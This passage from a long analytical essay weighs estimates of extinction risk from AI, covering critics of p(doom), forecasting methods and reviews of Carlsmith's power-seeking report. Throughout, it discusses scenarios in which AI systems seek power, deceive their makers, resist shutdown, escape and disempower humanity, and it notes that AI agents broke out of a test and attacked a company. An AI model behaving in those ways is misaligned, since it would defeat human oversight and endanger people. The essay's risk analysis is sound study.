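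These are three different claims, but people soon treated them as one. Coxon gave a deadline of about 2030 but no probability. Hubinger gave a probability, but for the decade ending in 2036. Marks included outcomes other than extinction. Even *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which criticizes the figure, describes it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

Hubinger's estimate was not unusual for the industry. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton had put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". The outside experts who objected in the following weeks mostly disputed whether such numbers are evidence of anything, and few offered a lower one. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die,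 but not from AI*, argues that the real answer to these claims is to address their framing, including who counts as an expert, rather than the probabilities.

### What the number measures

Shendruk, a data journalist, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". A rain forecast relies on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a hundred years of safety data. We can also check a weather forecaster's work by seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of the days when she gave rain a 10 percent chance.

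Hubinger's figure expresses how strongly he believes something, much like the odds at which a person would accept a bet. It can't be a measured frequency, because we have no other worlds like ours in which to count how often AI destroyed them. Using probability to express belief is legitimate, but we learn at least as much about Hubinger from the figure as about AI. Axios suggests that inside a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. To everyone else, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of disaster.

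Some people who produce these estimates acknowledge that the numbers are guesses. A talk at an effective altruism conference, *Will AI end everything?*, was subtitled "A guide to guessing". Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes that remark with approval. He compares p(doom) with the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped organise the 2022 tournament. Tetlock improved forecasting by making experts say exactly what they expected and by when, and then waiting to see if they were right. This method doesn't work for human extinction, as the tournament's organisers knew.

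Tetlock's latest project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, tries to avoid this problem by also asking about smaller disasters. AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a thousand lives or a billion pounds to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses may happen soon enough to test the forecasts. The forecasters currently put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050.

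Harford also doubts that an accurate number would help much. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered that much of that power might end up in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk was exactly 10 percent still wouldn't know whether to guard its laboratories, its data centres or its own officials.

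### Khlaaf on falsifiability

Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer who pointed out that nuclear facilities are air-gapped, makes a more basic objection in the CNN story carried by Scripps News: "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments." A claim is falsifiable if an observation could show it to be false.

"AI will kill everyone by 2036" passes this test, because anyone alive in 2037 could refute it. "There is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036" doesn't, because the person who says it also expects us to survive. Suppose we equally trust two forecasters, one who says 10 percent and one who says 0.1 percent. The first gives survival a 90 percent chance and the second 99.9 percent. If we are still here in 2037, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, lowers our trust in the first forecaster only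 from 50 percent to about 47 percent, so ten years of waiting would have taught us almost nothing about which forecaster to trust.

But the 0.1 percent estimate is just as hard to refute, and so are estimates of the chance of nuclear war, which governments still try to prevent. It is more useful to ask whether the individual steps are falsifiable. For example, researchers can test whether AI systems resist being switched off, and if many very capable systems never did, that would count against step 4. Nate Soares's version of the argument is harder to test, because he can dismiss almost any reassuring result from a present system as irrelevant to a future one. Michael Vermeer of RAND makes a similar complaint in the Los Angeles Times, where he calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they all involve untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction.

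### From a powerful machine to the last survivor

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, at first found Coxon's account of OpenAI and Anthropic plausible, though exaggerated about timing, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. On September 10, after Coxon had appeared on television with Anderson Cooper, Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon was a good witness to what people at the two companies believe. Marcus saw less reason to think that those people understand much about the world beyond their technical work, including how wars are fought.

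Marcus is willing to suppose that machines want to take over, that they are superintelligent and that nobody can unplug them. Even then, he says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how this would lead to the death of every human. He had already distinguished catastrophe from extinction in 2023. In Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he could imagine people using AI to stir up a crisis that ended in nuclear war, but on extinction he said, "I don't know."

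Marcus thinks superintelligence will presumably arrive one day, so he isn't rejecting step 1, and a defence of that step, such as Scott Alexander's in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, doesn't answer his question. Pinker had objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that grows from animals to people to all-knowing machines. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people.

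If Hubinger reached 10 percent by multiplying equal probabilities for steps 1 to 5, each would be about 63 percent, because 0.63 to the fifth power is roughly 0.1. His work on alignment gives him special knowledge of steps 3 and 4, but not of step 5, which depends on armies, governments and supply chains. If a military historian accepted his first four figures but put step 5 at 1 percent, the result would fall from 10 percent to 0.16 percent. Hubinger may not have reasoned like this, and other routes to extinction would add to the total. Still, readers who defer to his 10 percent because he is an expert on alignment are also deferring to his views on war.

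Sebastian Benthall reaches a similar conclusion from a formula that risk analysts use:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

A house near a river might have a 1 percent chance of flooding each year (the hazard), be worth $300,000 (the exposure) and lose 40 percent of its value in a flood (the vulnerability). Its owner can expect to lose an average of $1,200 a year.

People discussing extinction usually focus on the exposure, which is everyone alive, or everyone who might live before the sun burns out. The other two terms are harder to specify. If AI helps somebody design a virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and biologists are the people to ask whether any virus could kill everyone. If the fear is that machines will dominate us, Benthall would study how people have dominated one another in the past, who would pay to run the machines, and how easily humans could sabotage their supplies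 of energy and parts. He finds it odd that AI causes such alarm while weak public health systems and nuclear disarmament get so little attention. He argues that if a supervirus is possible, someone may invent it without AI, only later.

A delay could still be very valuable if people used the time to build the defences he wants. It is also reasonable to worry about a common cause of several hazards, just as a doctor treating a smoker's lungs and heart would also discuss the smoking.

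Benthall also mocks Marks's phrase, asking which outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction. Risk researchers' answer is the permanent loss of control in step 6. But that outcome involves a different vulnerability, so an estimate of the chance of extinction can't be used as an estimate of the chance of losing control.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), the Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, had already made the most detailed case against these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They ask what we would think if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years. We would want to see their evidence, because stating a probability doesn't make it credible. They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction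 from AI.

One way to estimate a probability is induction, or counting past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. We cannot tell from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

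Another is deduction from a trusted model. This works for asteroids, partly because small ones hit the Earth often. Scientists know how the frequency of impacts varies with asteroid size, so they can estimate the chance of an impact larger than any they have seen. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a humanlike system would need by comparing it with the brain. This estimate rests on much shakier assumptions, and it doesn't show whether people would lose control of the system.

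That leaves subjective judgement, where a forecaster in effect asks us to trust her because she has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting anything about aliens, and that no record can show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event. G knows it too but never gives a probability below 1 percent, so she describes a one in a million danger as one in a hundred. If F and G forecast different sets of events, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before F had a 95 percent chance of scoring better on a standard measure. If they answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough, but the 2022 tournament had only 172.

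Some scoring rules even reward G's habit. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high. This is a reason to suspect that estimates of extinction risk are inflated, though we can't tell from it by how much.

Narayanan and Kapoor object when a government uses such forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download. They don't object to academics making the forecasts or companies using them privately. They think a democratic government owes people reasons when it limits their freedom, and that a guess isn't good enough. But a government could give other reasons, such as the results of safety tests, so their argument counts more against relying on the forecasts than against regulation.

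### Two thousand centuries of survival

Some sceptics believe there is a good reference class, namely our own history. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, and haven't died out in any of them. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of something that has happened *k* times in *n* trials:

P = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so it gives a probability above zero even for an event that has never happened. With no extinctions in 2,000 centuries, it gives 1/2,002, or about 0.05 percent a century. With no extinctions in 20,000 decades, it gives about 0.005 percent a decade, and Hubinger's figure is at least 2,000 times that. A commenter on *AI might kill everyone*, a post on an effective altruist forum, instead uses the lifespan of a typical mammal species,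 about a million years, which suggests a risk of 0.001 percent a decade. The post itself puts the risk of doom from AI at a few percent.

Laplace's rule assumes that the trials are alike. This is reasonable for asteroids and volcanoes, which are no more dangerous in this century than in earlier ones. But no earlier century contained a machine that could outplan people, so our survival through those centuries is very little evidence about the risk from such a machine. If we count only the centuries in which such machines existed, *n* is zero and the rule gives a 50 percent chance of extinction. That number isn't credible either, because it is what the formula produces when it has no data.

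Our survival is also the only record we could have found, because extinct species don't calculate base rates.

History is better evidence of how vulnerable people are than of how dangerous AI is. People survived ice ages and plagues with hardly any technology, which supports RAND's view that humans are very hard to wipe out. But an AI could hunt down survivors, which an ice age can't do, and the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration started instead from large animals that went extinct. Both reference classes come from real history, and neither side can show that its own is the right one.

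### Whether governments can do without a number

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) draws on her experience at Metaculus, a forecasting website, to reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argues that assigning probabilities is useful even for rare or unique events. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. On that view, a person can assign a probability to anything she is unsure of, even without a reference class.

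That is a good defence of Hubinger's right to hold an estimate, but it gives no one else a reason to adopt it. Under Bayes' rule, people revise their beliefs when evidence arrives, so two people who start far apart and see little evidence will stay far apart, as the forecasters in the tournament did.

A better reply is that governments can't avoid the question. Suppose a programme of AI inspections costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If a government values each of the world's 8.3 billion lives at $1 million, the programme is worth its cost as long as the risk is above about 0.0012 percent, or one in 83,000. A government that refuses to pay is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it says nobody can know the risk.

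A refusal doesn't necessarily mean that an official thinks the risk is that low, because they might put it at 5 percent but think inspections are useless. But the example shows that a decision may not require a precise number. Someone who can't choose between 0.1 and 10 percent can still be confident that the risk is above one in 83,000.

Low estimates can also be alarming. A 0.01 percent chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 830,000 expected deaths, more than malaria causes in a year. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) reports a similar calculation, in which mathematicians would save more than eight million lives in expectation if they could lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to worry much more about climate change than about AI. In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal,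 gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and invited Gowers to advise his new institute.

Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried to be and wanted more people to think about it. He describes his earlier objections as "layer-1 arguments", the kind that occur to people when they first consider a subject and that have well-known answers. One was that an AI would need to have desires before it could want to kill us. He does not claim to be an expert and is still far too uncertain to defend any position. Harford and Gowers agree that nobody has a reliable estimate, but Gowers treats this as a reason to do research.

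### When tiny probabilities take over

Expected values can also justify absurd decisions. Suppose a stranger demands $100 and threatens to kill everyone on Earth with a secret device if he doesn't get it. Even if you think there is only a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected death toll among 8.3 billion people is more than eight, and saving eight lives is well worth $100. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. If we also count everyone who might live before the sun burns out, the same reasoning would justify giving him almost anything he asked for.

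The calculation about mathematicians has some of the same weakness. Nobody has shown that they could reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If they reduced it by only a millionth as much, they would still save about eight lives in expectation, which would justify a decent grant. Because almost any figure would lead to the same conclusion, the 0.1 figure gives it little support.

We can refuse to pay the mugger because we have no better reason to think that paying will prevent a disaster than to think it will cause one. But AI agents have already broken out of a test and attacked another company, and a leading alignment researcher says his company has no plan for controlling what comes next. These facts fall far short of showing that everyone will die, but they make the danger from AI more credible than the mugger's threat.

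It is harder to know whether a remedy would help or do harm. A long halt to AI development might prevent a catastrophe, or it might delay cures and give the lead to a less careful developer, and estimates of those effects are as uncertain as p(doom) itself. Expected-value reasoning therefore supports testing AI systems and studying how they fail more strongly than it supports a permanent ban, because such research is inexpensive and unlikely to make things much worse.

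Averages can also mislead. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million has an average estimate of about 0.5 percent, nearly all of it from the first possibility. Bates focuses on this kind of problem in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, an effective altruist foundation. He warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. His own best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 percent, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. Like Bates, effective altruists often disagree with one another by correcting a fault in the calculation and reporting a new number, whereas Harford doubts that the calculation was worth starting.

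### The complaint about distraction

Several of the critics also think talk of extinction draws attention away from other problems. Harford mentions nuclear war, financial collapse and pandemics. Shendruk points to a database of more than 1,600 incidents in which AI allegedly harmed someone or nearly did, including a fraud that cost an 86-year-old woman almost $1 million.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) noted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that such objections are common in the media but rare in academic journals. They restated three of the most popular as premises and conclusions so that others could check them. They call these the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument.

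In the version of the Distraction Argument that Swoboda and colleagues examine, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and draws the attention of companies and politicians to the future and away from the harm AI is doing now. Swoboda and colleagues agree that investment grew, with funding for generative AI rising nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid progress then frightened people. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. In response to the claim about executives, they point out that many academics, politicians and campaigners without the same financial interests also signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

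Distraction may still occur despite the lack of evidence, and it would be surprising if a story with 150 million views drew no attention away from other issues. But Axios observes that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres before extinction became a mainstream topic, so at least those worries were already getting attention. Even if the distraction argument is sound, it counts only against step 7, the claim that preventing extinction deserves priority, because a real danger can distract people as easily as an imaginary one.

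## One risk report reviewed by insiders and outsiders

Risk researchers and their critics seldom answer the same questions, so it is hard to tell exactly where they disagree. The reviews of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI are an exception. Starting in 2021, Open Philanthropy asked risk researchers, academic philosophers, people who work in computing and an economist to review the report and assign their own probabilities to its premises, which correspond to steps 1 to 6. It later paid for 21 superforecasters to do the same.

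### How Carlsmith got to 5 percent

Carlsmith estimated how likely each step was to come true by 2070 if all the earlier ones had. He gave a 65 percent chance that AI able to outplan people becomes feasible and an 80 percent chance that there are strong incentives to build it. He put 40 percent on alignment being much harder than making a system that merely looks good enough to use, and 65 percent on some systems then seeking power and doing a trillion dollars of damage. Finally, he gave 40 percent to this ending in permanent disempowerment and 95 percent to that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5 percent:

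0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He doubted step 2 mainly because collections of specialised programs might do most useful work without any system that plans. On step 3, he expected that building a system that would never seek power under any circumstances would be very difficult. But developers only need one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets, and he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On step 4, he expected smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond.

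He had limited confidence in the result. Low estimates for every step gave an overall probability of about 1 percent, and high estimates gave about 40 percent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the separate steps.

### Twelve reviews

Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published the reviews whose authors agreed to it, and added more over the next two years. The economist declined. Ten of the twelve published reviewers gave figures that fit into a table:

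| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo (risk researcher) | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland (risk researcher) | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda (risk researcher) | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Aschenbrenner (risk researcher) | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
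| Garfinkel (risk researcher) | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Levinstein (philosopher) | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Tarsney (philosopher) | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace (philosopher) | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Thorstad (philosopher) | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |

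Nate Soares combined some of the steps and estimated the risk at 77 percent or more. An anonymous academic computer scientist seemed almost certain of step 1 but put the probability of step 5 far below 1 percent and the overall risk below 0.001 percent.

Soares's estimate is nearly four million times Thorstad's. Profession is a poor guide to the reviewers' estimates, since two of the risk researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel, gave lower totals than three of the four philosophers. Not all the philosophers were outsiders, since Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad worked at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre with close ties to effective altruism. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, is the clearest outsider among the named reviewers.

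Halving the figure for any one step halves the product, so the ratio between two people's answers determines how much that step contributes to their disagreement. Thorstad's figures for steps 3 and 5 are 1/400 and 1/80 of Carlsmith's. No single step explains the disagreement among the other answers in the table, which vary about ninefold on steps 1 and 4 and about fivefold on steps 3 and 5.

Reviewers could also reach the same total for very different reasons. Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2 percent. Wallace thought it unlikely that sufficiently capable AI would exist by 2070, but he expected it to be very dangerous if people built it without aligning it. The engineer was confident that capable AI was coming but doubted that it would seek power harmfully. If both became certain that such AI would exist by 2070 and changed nothing else, Wallace's estimate would rise to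 about 17 percent and the engineer's to only 2.5 percent. Rapid progress in AI since 2021 should therefore worry Wallace far more than the engineer.

Wallace has since supported efforts to reduce the risk. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* lists him among the philosophers who signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He could have signed it without changing his mind, because a 2 percent chance of losing humanity's future is reason enough to sign.

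### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Open Philanthropy paid $231,000 to Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, for the second set of reviews. Ten of the 21 superforecasters had expertise in AI. They gave their first answers alone, in September 2022. They then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and updated their forecasts in May 2023. The table gives the median answers:

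| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone | Superforecasters in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable AI is feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Harmful power-seeking | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

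The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about the first three steps, including the difficulty of alignment, and much less confident about the last three. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith multiplies their medians from May 2023 and gets a 10 percent chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. His own figures give 14 percent, so the two sides' combined estimates seem to stay close until very late in the argument.

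But multiplying medians can mislead. Three forecasters might each be certain of two steps in a three-step argument and give the other a 1 percent chance, with each doubting a different step. The median for every step would be 100 percent, and so would their product, although all three forecasters would put the conclusion at 1 percent. The product can also be lower than the forecasters' own estimates suggest. Between the superforecasters' first and last answers, the product of their medians fell from 0.9 to 0.2 percent, while the median of their overall estimates rose from 0.3 to 1 percent.

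It is safer to multiply each person's answers first and then take the median. We can do this for the first round, because Carlsmith published the individual figures:

| Chance that all steps up to this one come true | Carlsmith | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 21% | 14% |
| Step 4 | 14% | 2.5% |
| Step 5 | 5% | 0.1% |

The superforecasters were only slightly more sceptical than Carlsmith that people would end up with dangerous, hard-to-align systems. The gap grew roughly fourfold at step 4, because they doubted that such systems would do enormous damage in practice, and a further eightfold at step 5, because they expected people to recover from any such damage.

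The answers to step 6 are harder to interpret. In the first round, the median was 20 percent among the superforecasters with expertise in AI and about 95 percent among the others. Some who gave low answers may think that AI would run the world well, or that people could flourish without being in charge. Others may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction. Carlsmith is reluctant to defer to superforecasters on step 6 because he considers it largely an ethical question, and a good forecasting record doesn't make someone a better judge of ethics.

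The superforecasters with AI expertise were also more sceptical about step 4, with a median of 13.5 percent compared with 40 percent for the others. Their overall estimates ranged from zero to 15 percent, with a median of 0.15 percent. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the figures don't support the idea that superforecasters are sceptical because they know too little about AI.

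Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat after seeing the results. Most of the written arguments didn't persuade him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions that take decades to settle. He had also already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does. But he admits that higher figures from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in his view, so to be consistent, he had to become less confident when their figures were lower. He conceded more than most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration did.

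He also suspects that good forecasters are better at weighing considerations than at thinking of new ones. If so, their written reasons could look ordinary to him even when their estimates are better than his.

The deadline explains some of the gap, as it did in the 2022 tournament. When Good Judgment asked about the period up to 2200, and told the superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, they gave a 6 percent chance that losing control of it would end humanity or drastically curtail its future. But they gave artificial general intelligence only a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2070, after putting step 1 at 80 percent. The definitions differ, since a system could satisfy step 1 by outperforming people in just a few fields that confer power. Carlsmith isn't sure that this justifies such different estimates.

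### Whether a long chain understates the risk

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" and agrees with its conclusion, but his estimate of the risk is about 15 times Carlsmith's. One of his complaints is that multiplying a long series of probabilities usually gives too small a number, an error Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple stage fallacy.

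Many people hesitate to call anything more than 90 percent likely. If they give 90 percent to each of six steps in an argument, the conclusion gets 53 percent. Dividing the same argument into 20 steps, each still at 90 percent, lowers that to 12 percent.

When people estimate the chance of a later step, they also forget to assume that the earlier ones have come true. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is hard, steps 3, 4 and 5 each have a 90 percent chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. Each step then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. But the steps tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5 percent. Someone estimating correctly would give step 3 a 50 percent chance, then raise steps 4 and 5 to 82 and 89 percent, because each step that comes true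 makes it more likely that alignment is hard.

The conclusion can also be true if one of the steps is false. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his total for scenarios that don't fit his premises.

Some reviewers' answers show signs of the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates for the steps multiply to 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent. Garfinkel later wrote that his total of 0.4 percent had surprised him, and that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. One superforecaster's step estimates multiply to 0.4 percent, but their overall estimate was 15 percent. We can't tell from these gaps which number is better, since an overall guess may reflect a person's general mood about AI more than anything they have thought through.

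Carlsmith recast the argument as three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is a weak test because he was already used to the six premises.

Dividing an argument into too few steps can cause the opposite mistake. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that if nobody breaks a claim into parts, people may not notice how many things have to be true at once. A reader who thinks each step of a six-step story is 80 percent likely may believe the whole story, although its probability is only 26 percent. Readers can also easily miss one weak step among five plausible ones. If Thorstad is right about step 3, the risk can't exceed 0.1 percent even if every other step is certain.

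Soares and Eli Lifland also thought Carlsmith had set up the chain in the wrong direction. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland argues that people should think about how to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how to avoid one particular catastrophe. Six things with a 70 percent chance each have a 12 percent chance of all happening. The risk is therefore 12 percent if we treat catastrophe as needing six things to go wrong, but 88 percent if we treat survival as needing six things to go right.

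If many companies can each build a dangerous system, all of them have to be careful year after year, so it makes sense to estimate the risk from a chain of things that must go right. A chain of things that must go wrong makes more sense if a disaster requires one system to deceive its makers, escape and overpower everyone. A forecaster can estimate the risk both ways and check that the answers are compatible.

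Correcting these errors would raise Garfinkel's estimate perhaps fivefold and Kokotajlo's by half. Corrections of that size could not explain why Soares's and Thorstad's estimates differ by a factor of nearly four million, so the two must disagree about the steps themselves.

### What sceptical insiders doubt

Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, agreed with much of the report and thought Carlsmith's estimate was closer to his own than to those of the most pessimistic researchers. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the reviewers' questionnaire, he called instrumental convergence the least convincing part. He was also wary of talk about a machine's "objectives", because it suggests that alignment means giving it the right ones.

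He questioned whether the danger would come from a single powerful mind. Thousands of people and many pieces of software contributed to the International Space Station, and nobody could have designed it alone. AI might do such work in the same way, with many limited systems passing tasks to one another. In that case, we might learn more from how institutions go wrong than from evolution or human psychology, and keeping people at key points in the process would be a more promising safeguard. Carlsmith agreed that his abstractions might mislead here. Google is an agent in some sense, but predictions that treat it as a very large person will often be wrong. He added that we could end up understanding neither the neural networks nor the organisations they form.

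Garfinkel had been criticising older versions of the argument since 2018. In talks and interviews, he complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had assumed that a machine's abilities would leap suddenly and that engineers would develop those abilities separately from its goals. In practice, training shapes both, so a cleaning robot that smashes the crockery hasn't yet learned to clean a house well.

Wallace and the software engineer raised a similar objection. Wallace suspected that people would have to understand an AI's motivations to build such a capable planner, and the engineer thought that further progress might require better control over how AI makes decisions. Their objection is a good reason to expect unreliable systems to be less useful, but it is less reassuring about a system that does its job very well while people are checking.

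Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, published a long list of counterarguments in 2022. One is that an AI's values could differ slightly from ours without causing a disaster. Image generators have learned from examples what human faces look like, and they don't leave out the nose, even though nobody gave them a complete definition of a face. AI systems might learn human values well enough in the same way. Another is that corporations are more capable than any individual and have goals that differ from the public's, yet they haven't disempowered humanity. Carlsmith had partly anticipated this argument, noting that corporations still depend on human abilities and that human values guide them, which wouldn't be true of a company run entirely by machines.

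Grace thinks people who worry about AI often treat any pressure, however small, as irresistible. Companies may face some pressure to build AI that pursues goals, but that doesn't mean they will quickly build AI that pursues them without limit. This objection is mostly about how strong the pressure is, and it fits into Carlsmith's framework as a lower probability for step 2 or 3.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers who have long debated with the community around Yudkowsky, went further in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*. They argued that developers have far more control over a neural network than parents have over a child, because developers can inspect and adjust every connection in the network and test it as often as they like. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent. One reply is that a developer can read every number in a network without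 knowing what the numbers do. Whether researchers can learn this in time is a technical question, on which an alignment researcher's knowledge should count for more than an economist's or a virologist's.

### An insider who trusted rival powers

Aschenbrenner had written about the economics of existential risk but described himself as less immersed in the debate about AI. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) accepted Carlsmith's figures for steps 2, 3 and 4. He lowered the figures for steps 1, 5 and 6, for reasons that many outside experts would have shared.

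He saw society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. He said China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, a huge army and very bad aims, yet hasn't taken over the world. Amazon is powerful and doesn't share humanity's goals, but laws and competitors limit what it can do. He expected a misaligned AI to face the same resistance, with other AI systems defending networks against it. Governments could also send their navies to intercept its supply of chips, or fire missiles at its data centres.

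Carlsmith answered that rivalry among AI systems wouldn't necessarily protect people. He imagined very powerful systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold one another in check indefinitely while humans lost all influence. He also expected misalignment to be correlated, because if nobody knows how to align such systems, everyone who builds one will get a misaligned one. And running a powerful system takes much less computing power than training it, so destroying a few data centres might not be enough to stop one.

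They also disagreed about accidents. Aschenbrenner could imagine people containing a frightening failure, then imposing a moratorium during which weaker AI helped to solve alignment. Carlsmith thought this required an AI in a narrow range of ability, strong enough to scare the whole world into giving up a profitable technology but too weak to succeed. Aschenbrenner's scenario doesn't strictly need a global moratorium, though. A series of smaller failures could lead to better safeguards without any one of them frightening everybody, as happened in aviation.

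Aschenbrenner wrote that his estimate could change substantially if research showed that AI was likely to improve itself very suddenly, or that many systems were likely to deceive people in the same way for years. He later worked on alignment at OpenAI, and in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* he argued that general intelligence by 2027 was plausible and that a rapid explosion in machine intelligence could follow. He has therefore abandoned his 25 percent estimate for step 1 and changed his view of sudden self-improvement considerably, but we can't infer from this what he would now say about step 5.

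### Thorstad on inflated estimates and priorities

Thorstad's objections are more radical. He wanted a positive argument that AI would seek power, and without one he saw little reason to give step 3 more than one chance in a thousand. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, he raises five challenges to mathematical results about power-seeking, including a result that Soares co-wrote in 2015. He also argues, in a long blog series called *Exaggerating the Risks*, that effective altruists' estimates of the risks from AI, climate change and engineered diseases greatly exceed what the evidence supports.

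Even so, Thorstad's figure of 0.1 percent is hard to defend as a measure of uncertainty. A missing argument is a reason not to believe a claim, but it isn't usually a reason to be 99.9 percent sure that the claim is false. The figure makes more sense if he thinks that a claim this specific and unusual should start with a very low probability and needs strong evidence to raise it. Carlsmith had some of the same doubt, and wrote that his whole picture seemed like "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

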